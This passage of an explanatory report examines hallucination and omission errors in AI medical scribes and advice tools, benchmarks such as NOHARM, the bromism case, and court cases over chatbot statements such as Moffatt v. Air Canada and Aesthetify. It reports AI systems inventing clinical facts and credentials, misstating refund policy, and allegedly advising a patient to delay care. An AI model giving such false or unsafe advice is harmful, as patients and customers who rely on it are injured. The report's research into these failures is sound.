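Both of those studies tested OpenAI's models directly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of a commercial scribe in a working clinic at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of their own drafts. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of these drafts and omissions in 18%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they rated an error as a potentially serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another falsely said that a patient had diabetes. The physicians usually assessed the drafts from memory some hours after the visit, so they may have missed some errors.

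Ontario tested 20 AI scribes on simulated conversations before offering them to doctors, and the province's auditor general published the results in May 2026. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, nine of the 20 fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important mental health details in at least one test. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that some notes also included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. The figures are also counts of products that failed at least once, so they don't measure the share of notes with errors.

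Fox and colleagues ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note for errors in twelve separate passes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute the more important suspected errors, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This process upheld at least one error in 177 notes (31.3%), counting omissions and misplaced text as well as hallucinations.

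The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gives half that dose. The second largest group was invented names and sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe wrote "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. Many hospitals would link the scribe to a patient record that supplies the name and date. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

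Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and confirmed 32 of 33. They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. Either the models were too strict, or the clinicians tended to accept whatever a machine had flagged. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, though they used none of its products in the study.

### Why published rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%

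*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest is the sentence-level rate from Asgari and colleagues. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the studies count. An extreme case is *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial that asked staff whether they had seen any hallucinations.

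| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinated sentences | 1.47% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Drafts with a hallucination | 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any verified error | 31.3% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries with a hallucination | 42% |
| C.D. Howe Institute, on Ontario's tests | Products that hallucinated | 45% |
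| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | Surveyed staff who reported hallucinations | 47% |

Most of the gap between 1.47% and 42% in the first and fourth rows could come from counting sentences in one study and documents in the other. Both teams used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found could have affected at most 36% of the notes, if each one was in a different note.

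Accuracy also depends on the model and the task. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, had small models summarise German reports on the removal of blood clots after a stroke. When a summary gave the number of passes the catheter had needed, one model was right 76% of the time and another 41%. In one case, a patient had bled during the procedure. The researchers examined four of the models closely, and none of the four mentioned the bleeding. The summaries stated that there had been no complications.

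Studies also define hallucination differently. Williams and colleagues counted a false statement as a hallucination only if the correct information was absent from the original note, and otherwise called it an inaccuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences were counted as supported.

The reviewer's instructions can greatly change how many notes are flagged, even when the notes and the list of possible errors stay the same. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the candidate errors in 115 of their notes twice. It flagged 27.8% of the notes under a strict instruction to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, and 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8% under the strict instruction.

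An advertised error rate means little without knowing how it was measured, and Pieces Technologies has reached a settlement over the rates it claimed. NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but according to Fox and colleagues it sets no standard for measuring one.

### Notes written by clinicians

Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by clinicians. Notes generated with the study's fixed-format prompt averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions. The comparison favours the model, because the researchers chose a prompt that was among the best in 18 experiments and because different reviewers counted the clinicians' errors.

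Clinicians' notes did better than AI-written notes in studies where reviewers rated both. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher on all six measures, including correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06). Fox and colleagues describe a larger comparison by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which 30 raters judged notes from eleven AI scribes and 18 people without knowing which was which. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The high rate for physicians, who were present at the visits, suggests that the raters defined hallucination broadly, but the scribe's rate was still higher under the same definition.

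The version the doctor signs is the one that affects patients, so an imperfect draft could still lead to a better record if the doctor corrects it well.

### What review and signature catch

Regulators rely heavily on that correction. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, found that checking by the clinician is the safeguard the documents most clearly agree on, though they define it differently. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, and Fox and colleagues explain that this decision depends on the review taking place. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found wrong drugs and diagnoses in their output.

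There is little evidence on how well physician review works, and it is indirect. At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes that had editing data. They may have read the unchanged notes carefully, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problems, and they may have corrected only the style of heavily edited ones. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so the amount of work behind a signature probably varies widely.

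Fox and colleagues summarise a scribe vendor's 2026 preprint in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated flags may have been wrong or trivial, but if most were right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the notes with errors, even though they were looking for them. A doctor at the end of a clinic has less time and more reason to trust the draft. At the UC Davis rate, only about one draft in 19 has a potentially serious error, so automation bias can easily develop.

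The time needed for a proper review is also uncertain. Physicians at UC Davis took a median of 38 seconds to enter their assessments in a survey, but that excludes the time spent reading the note. To find omissions, a reader has to go back over the consultation. In Asgari and colleagues' material, the average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note 29, so a full check means reading a transcript nearly four times as long as the note. That could take up much of the time the scribe saved.

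Doctors who can't check everything could start with allergies and medication, examination findings, the patient's identity and the diagnosis, where Fox and colleagues found the most important errors. They also recommend checking for plans written up as finished actions. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

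An AI scribe can make checking faster by linking each sentence of the note to the part of the transcript it came from. A link would probably have exposed the invented aspirin allergy, because it would have led to an inaudible answer. It would have helped less with the thumb splint, because the doctor did say the words, and the reader would have had to read the next sentence to see the retraction. If the speech recogniser mishears a drug name, the note will match the transcript, and the reader can find the mistake only by listening to the recording. Links also don't reveal omissions, because the note contains no sentence to link from.

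Automated checking has the same weakness. In tests that Fox and colleagues report from a companion paper, language models compared notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at distinguishing notes with added or altered content from clean notes, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting omissions. Models detected omissions better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes, and another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, by contrast, extracting facts first made GPT-4 write worse notes.

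Giving the scribe more information can prevent some omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also received video of simulated interviews about patients' medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. The other 36 were false entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies.

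## Medical advice to doctors and patients

Doctors cannot check AI advice against a transcript, as they can with an AI-written note of a consultation. Whether a patient should have another dose of a drug, for example, is a matter of medical judgment, and an answer can be harmful without containing any invented facts. Some researchers therefore test advice by asking what could happen to the patient if a doctor followed it.

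### Rating actions by the harm they could do

One of the most detailed tests of this kind is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark that a group centred on Stanford University released in June 2026 and has since revised. It uses written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists about real patients. The group selected 100 of these consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details that might identify the patient. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which gave another 1,000 variants.

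To build a marking scheme, the group had eight language models propose things a doctor might do in each case, both sensible and dangerous. Merging the duplicates left 4,249 actions. Twenty-nine physicians rated them from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each action. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less means a doctor should not. An answer contains a severe error if it omits an action that all three physicians rated 9, or recommends one that all three rated 1.

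In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, contacting her oncologist before any further treatment and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it reasonable to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. That advice could endanger her even if every fact in the answer were true. NOHARM therefore measures more than hallucination, and its error rates don't show how often a model made something up.

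The group tested 20 general models and four clinical RAG tools, which draw on medical articles and guidelines. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A blank answer would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases because it omits everything. Every system was therefore safer than no advice, although the worst one's error rate was two thirds that of a blank answer.

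The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. This is good evidence for those products, but it doesn't show that retrieval was the reason. Their developers also give them detailed hidden instructions, and many of the tools did better without the group's prompt asking for a complete answer, while general models needed that prompt to do their best. NOHARM doesn't check citations, so a tool could give sound advice and attribute it to the wrong guideline. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) reported the opposite ranking on other tests.

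### Why a check on the answer misses omissions

More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A grounding check can't catch these because it only examines claims the answer makes, just as links to a transcript don't reveal what a clinical note leaves out. Suppose an answer recommends three appropriate blood tests but doesn't say that the patient needs to go to hospital today. The check would find a guideline supporting each test and pass the answer.

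NOHARM's main score has a separate term for what is missing. Precision (P) is the share of an answer's recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate, and recall (R) is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included. Both are weighted by severity, with a severe item counting 24, a moderate one 8 and a mild one 1. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

If the hospital visit is severe and the three blood tests are moderate, the appropriate actions have a total weight of 24 + 3 × 8 = 48. The answer covers 24 of that, so its recall is 50%. Its precision is 100% and its F1 is 67%.

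Computing recall requires a list of what the answer should have contained. Physicians supplied one for NOHARM's cases, but a doctor with a new patient doesn't have one. A second model can partly substitute for the list, because it may include something the first one left out. In the group's tests, answers revised by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than answers revised by the model that wrote them. But the benefit depended on a strong model making the final revision, and some combinations did worse than a single good model.

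The share of omissions may exaggerate the danger to patients. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which an experienced doctor might arrange without being told. However, the grader agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

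### What physicians did with good suggestions

The same group ran a randomized experiment with 101 practising generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six of the cases, two under each of three conditions:

- conventional resources, meaning internet searches and medical reference works without AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resources they liked, including commercial medical AI products.

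In this crossover design, each physician worked under every condition and so served as their own comparison. The order of the conditions varied between physicians. The group scored all 606 plans with the marking scheme it had used for the models.

AI assistance improved the plans only modestly, and assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. The chat transcripts help explain why. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions, including the bad ones, their plans would have scored higher than both what they wrote and what GPT-5.4 wrote for them. So the physicians must have contributed useful actions that the model missed.

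The transcripts don't show whether physicians rejected the missing suggestions, overlooked them or thought them too obvious to write down. Many hardly used the assistant. In the records, only 72 of the 101 physicians sent it any messages, and they did so in 222 cases, with an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians who sent more messages did not write better plans.

This is almost the opposite of automation bias. The experiment could not measure that bias well, because the group did not plant errors in GPT-5.4's advice to see who would follow them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists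 fell from about 82% to about 46%.

The two results are compatible because a doctor may leave out a useful addition to a plan that already looks complete, yet accept a wrong answer to a difficult question. Review by a doctor is therefore an unreliable safeguard against both omissions and false statements. Warning doctors to be more sceptical might lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to leave out useful additions more often.

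### Compared with the care patients would otherwise get

Whether a doctor should use a system with an error rate of 2.9% or 24.6% depends on what the doctor would do without it. In a comparison published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft tested its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and human physicians on simulated cases.

In the *SDBench* simulation (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), the system or physician starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper has the full case and gives out only the information requested. If the case doesn't include a test result, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one, so that the system or physician can't infer from a missing result that the test was irrelevant. Another program scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

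According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs and a fifth reviews the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and gave a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost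 teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

In this case, GPT-5 settled on an explanation too early and gave too little weight to the symptoms that didn't fit. This wasn't a hallucination in the narrow sense, since the symptoms it relied on were real. An opponent assigned to ask about the bleeding gums might have exposed the mistake, which checking GPT-5's statements against a textbook could have missed.

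The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists working alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the test did not include specialists working together on difficult cases, which is how a large hospital might handle them. The journal also selects hard cases, while most patients have more common illnesses. The emergency department results better reflect ordinary practice, and the gap there was smaller but still large. The simulation doesn't show whether patients would have had better outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients use the system and physicians assess them independently.

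In NOHARM's experiment, the leading models also outscored unaided physicians on treatment plans. The marking scheme may favour the models, because language models proposed the actions it scores and it rewards long, complete lists, while busy doctors write short plans and fill in the rest as they go. Even so, both studies suggest that a generalist who refuses AI advice because it is sometimes wrong could make more mistakes without it. The case for refusing is stronger where a specialist is available quickly.

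### A false detail in the question

Both studies gave the AI systems accurate information. In practice, a doctor might paste in a record with a mistake in it, such as the aspirin allergy that an AI scribe invented from an inaudible answer. To test how models handle such mistakes, Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical or imaging sign, or disease. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail instead of questioning it.

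Across six models, this happened in 66% of answers on average. Adding instructions to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always choose the most probable next token made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because when an invented disease is presented as real in the prompt, a fluent discussion of it may well be the most probable continuation.

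The warning is easy to add and clearly worthwhile, but on average it left two thirds of the errors in place. It also has to counteract the rest of the prompt, where the false detail appears among real symptoms and test results and nothing marks it as suspicious. Legal research tools had similar trouble with plausible false premises.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) reports a related test that dentists at Istanbul Health and Technology University ran in May and June 2026. They asked five models 100 orthodontics questions each, with no web search. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent brand of brace listed among real ones. The dentists sorted the errors in the 500 answers by what a clinician who believed them might do. One answer could contain errors of several kinds.

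| Possible effect of the error | Example | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the treatment | A detailed account of a protocol that doesn't exist | 13.0% |
| Wastes time or money | Specifications for a non-existent brace | 19.6% |
| Makes the answer harder to verify | A citation that neither of two databases contains | 84.0% |
| Any hallucination | | 89.8% |

Most of the 89.8% therefore comes from citations. The overall rate falls to 74.2% if citations are counted only when a completed search found nothing, and not when the search itself failed.

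The 13% rate is low partly because 55 of the questions contained no trap, and the coding rules largely confined treatment-changing errors to the other 45. If all 65 answers with such errors came from those 45 questions, the rate on them was about 29%. The 13% also depends on how the researchers defined a serious error. They didn't count an invented protocol if the answer expressed any doubt, and they treated an untraceable reference as an obstacle to checking, not a danger to the patient.

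The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of errors that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. A hospital that chose the model with the fewest hallucinations might therefore get one that is better at citations but about as likely as the others to recommend an imaginary treatment. These errors also clustered heavily on the same questions. If different models accept the same false details, using one to check another will catch fewer of them. Some of the clustering comes from the scoring, though, because only certain invented details could lead to an error that changes treatment.

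The newest of the five models in this test was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Allaf and Ozcan gave the models no warning prompt. Their results show that the weakness Omar and colleagues found is also present in a model released after that study. They don't show how the best models of late 2026 behave or whether a warning works better on them.

### The man who replaced table salt

Patients can ask a chatbot for advice without a doctor to judge the answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of harm. A 60-year-old man, worried about the health effects of table salt (sodium chloride), wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

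He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* reports that he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there and tried to escape. He had bromism, a poisoning caused by taking in too much bromide over time. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, and in the early twentieth century bromism was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

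The doctors never saw the original conversation, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had hallucinated. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

If the man received a reply like that, the statement about bromide was true but in the wrong context. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, and a grounding check would probably have approved the answer if it was compared with a chemistry text that described this use. The reply failed because it didn't say that people shouldn't eat bromide. If ChatGPT instead told him that he could season his food with sodium bromide, that was false and a hallucination under any definition.

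The first explanation seems more likely because the doctors got such a reply themselves, but their test can't confirm it. ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question, and the man may have asked several times or used a different version. He might also have misread a reasonable answer. The case report shows that ChatGPT could produce information that might lead to his mistake, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT recommended what he did.

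A pharmacist would probably have asked what the substitute was for. The question also contained a false premise, because most people who eat less salt for their health are concerned about sodium, which sodium bromide also contains. Correcting the premise would have removed any reason to replace chloride. To do that, a chatbot has to find out what the user is trying to achieve instead of answering only the literal question.

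Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service, which state that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. That disclaimer would have done little to help someone who thought his question was about food.

### Good answers that users couldn't use

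In a randomized experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well chatbots help the public with medical decisions (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

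| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. The product would have seemed useful from the first row alone, at least for identifying conditions.

Information was lost in both directions. Users often left important symptoms out of their first message, as Lou and Shin expect of people who bring legal problems to a chatbot. The models tended to mention several possible conditions, and users had to work out which one fitted. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a user in Britain part of an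 American telephone number and then Australia's emergency number.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The experiment is most useful as a warning about tests like NOHARM and Microsoft's simulation, which give a model a well-prepared case or a competent questioner. AI assistance improved the plans of physicians in the NOHARM experiment, who knew which facts about a patient mattered, but not those of the Oxford participants, who lacked that knowledge.

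A resident doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes how a misleading chatbot answer can still do some good. A patient had asked about a mildly abnormal test result and received a dramatic recommendation that ignored the clinical context. The patient understood the answer correctly and trusted it, but also brought it to the appointment, where the doctor acted as the guardrail and could explain the result. The man who bought sodium bromide did not have an appointment like this between getting his answer and buying the chemical.

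In an April 2026 *BMJ Open* study, researchers asked five popular chatbots health questions that have clear, evidence-based answers and judged half of the replies "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. This half includes incomplete as well as inaccurate replies, so it isn't a hallucination rate.

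### Links to clinics that sell the treatment

Chatbots that search the web can support their health advice with links, but the source may be selling something. In Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), the health scientist Jeremy Snyder describes a test of six chatbots with questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" Clinics sell stem cell treatments for all three conditions, often with claims that the evidence doesn't support. Snyder's team ran 540 queries from five cities in Europe and North America and collected 5,025 links.

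Of those links, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments, which is about two in an average answer. Research institutions supplied 49.1%, and government and other public bodies only 3.7%. The share of links to sellers varied enormously:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

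These figures describe the sources, not the accuracy of each answer, since a chatbot could link to a clinic while warning that the clinic's treatment is unproven. But Snyder says the chatbots presented the information as "a sort of ground truth" with a link that appeared reputable, and the team warns that users might skip medical advice as a result.

Suppose a chatbot writes that stem cells can improve speech in autistic children and links to a clinic's page that makes the same claim. The advice is unsound because the clinic's claim has no good evidence behind it. But the page exists and contains the claim, so there is no reference failure or content-grounding failure. An automated grounding check would mark the sentence as supported, and a careful parent who clicked on the link would also find the claim there.

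Of the links to for-profit businesses, 17.3% led to providers of applied behaviour analysis, a contested therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers believe that these providers had published pages about stem cells to attract search traffic. A retriever that ranks pages by how well they match the question will tend to rank such pages highly.

The gap between 53% and 0.8% suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem by choosing sources carefully, although the study doesn't explain the differences. A medical chatbot could search only guidelines, research and public health sites, much as legal research tools search a publisher's own collection. It would then miss some useful material, such as a clinic's opening hours or a patient group's practical advice. It could still quote a weak study from a respectable institution, since nearly half of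 the links in this test went to research institutions.

Snyder advises users to consider the motives of whoever is behind a link. This is easy when the page has a price list, but harder when a clinic describes its product in the language of a scientific paper. He says less scrupulous companies often target conditions that affect children, whose parents may be desperate for something that works.

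## Companies held responsible for what their systems say

Lawyers are responsible for the briefs they sign, and doctors for the notes they sign. Because nobody signs a chatbot's reply, a court may have to decide who pays when a customer believes one and loses money. The best-known decision on this question concerns a refund of a few hundred dollars.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's reply, which invited customers who had "already travelled" to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

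The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page, to which it linked the words "bereavement fares". The policy on that page does not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November, but the airline refused it. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

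Moffatt had no lawyer and took the claim to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to claiming the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and the airline's argument is usually quoted in his words. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

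Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada said Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one part against another.

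He awarded $650.88 in damages, which interest and fees raised to $812.02. (The itemised fares in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two of the sums are out by $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.)

The decision in the Air Canada case does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although many lists of AI hallucinations include the case. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. A badly written script could have produced the same reply. Either way, the airline already had a page with the correct information, so retrieving it would not have been enough. A person or program also had to compare the chatbot's answer with that page before customers saw it.

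### A clinic's chatbot and Google's summaries

Aesthetify, a German company that sells cosmetic treatments, has two managing directors who are doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment, although neither man has completed specialist training. In reply to two more questions, it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment.

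According to Aesthetify, an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on the company's own website texts and FAQs, which contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. If so, the chatbot gave false answers even though its sources were accurate. The website had advertised that other doctors at the clinic held the surgical title, so the model may have attributed the title to the directors as well.

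Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody controlled its individual answers. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument, partly because of how the company had fixed the problem. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist), and had added a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court reasoned that a company able to do this had enough control over the chatbot to be held responsible for it. The filter is a crude guardrail, since it presumably also blocks true statements about doctors who hold the title.

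The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich decided a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes for search results. A search for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced a summary beginning with "Yes". The summary linked the publisher to a dubious business and described subscription traps. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that none of the linked pages made that connection; the first source listed did not mention the publisher.

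German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that Google could not use this protection, because the summary was Google's own statement. The judges also noted that Google could check such a summary, at least by comparing it with the web pages it was based on, as a grounding check does. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the court also reasoned that the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites for a claim those websites had never made.

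The Munich ruling is an interim injunction about two companies' reputations, and it decides nothing about medical or legal advice. Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the same principle covers any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

### American lawsuits over legal and medical advice

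No American court appeared to have decided a similar case by mid-June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Several pending lawsuits go further than the German cases because they target the developer of a general chatbot over advice it gave. Their claims are so far only allegations.

The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in Illinois over legal advice that ChatGPT gave to Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon alleges that ChatGPT pushed her to breach the settlement and file dozens of pointless motions. The insurer also says ChatGPT invented a case, "Carr v. Gateway, Inc."

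The medical lawsuits are in California. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o told him that his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious, and that he should stay "recliner-bound" until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. He followed the advice, and a couple of weeks later he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lung's arteries). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

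Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a wrongful death case, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, in which a family says ChatGPT recommended drug doses. The family relies on ordinary claims such as negligence and defective design, and on a California law against AI that makes its medical advice appear to come from a licensed person. The family wants the court to order OpenAI to pause its healthcare products.

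Nippon, Winters and the Turner-Scott family all accuse OpenAI of practising a profession without a licence. If a court accepted this, the company could be held responsible even where the advice was accurate, because even good advice requires a licence. The plaintiffs who claim injury would still have to show that the advice caused it. This may be hard in a case like Winters's, where the chatbot did not cause the illness and the dispute is about delayed treatment.

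AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the injured person was partly at fault.

### What a disclaimer does for the company and the user

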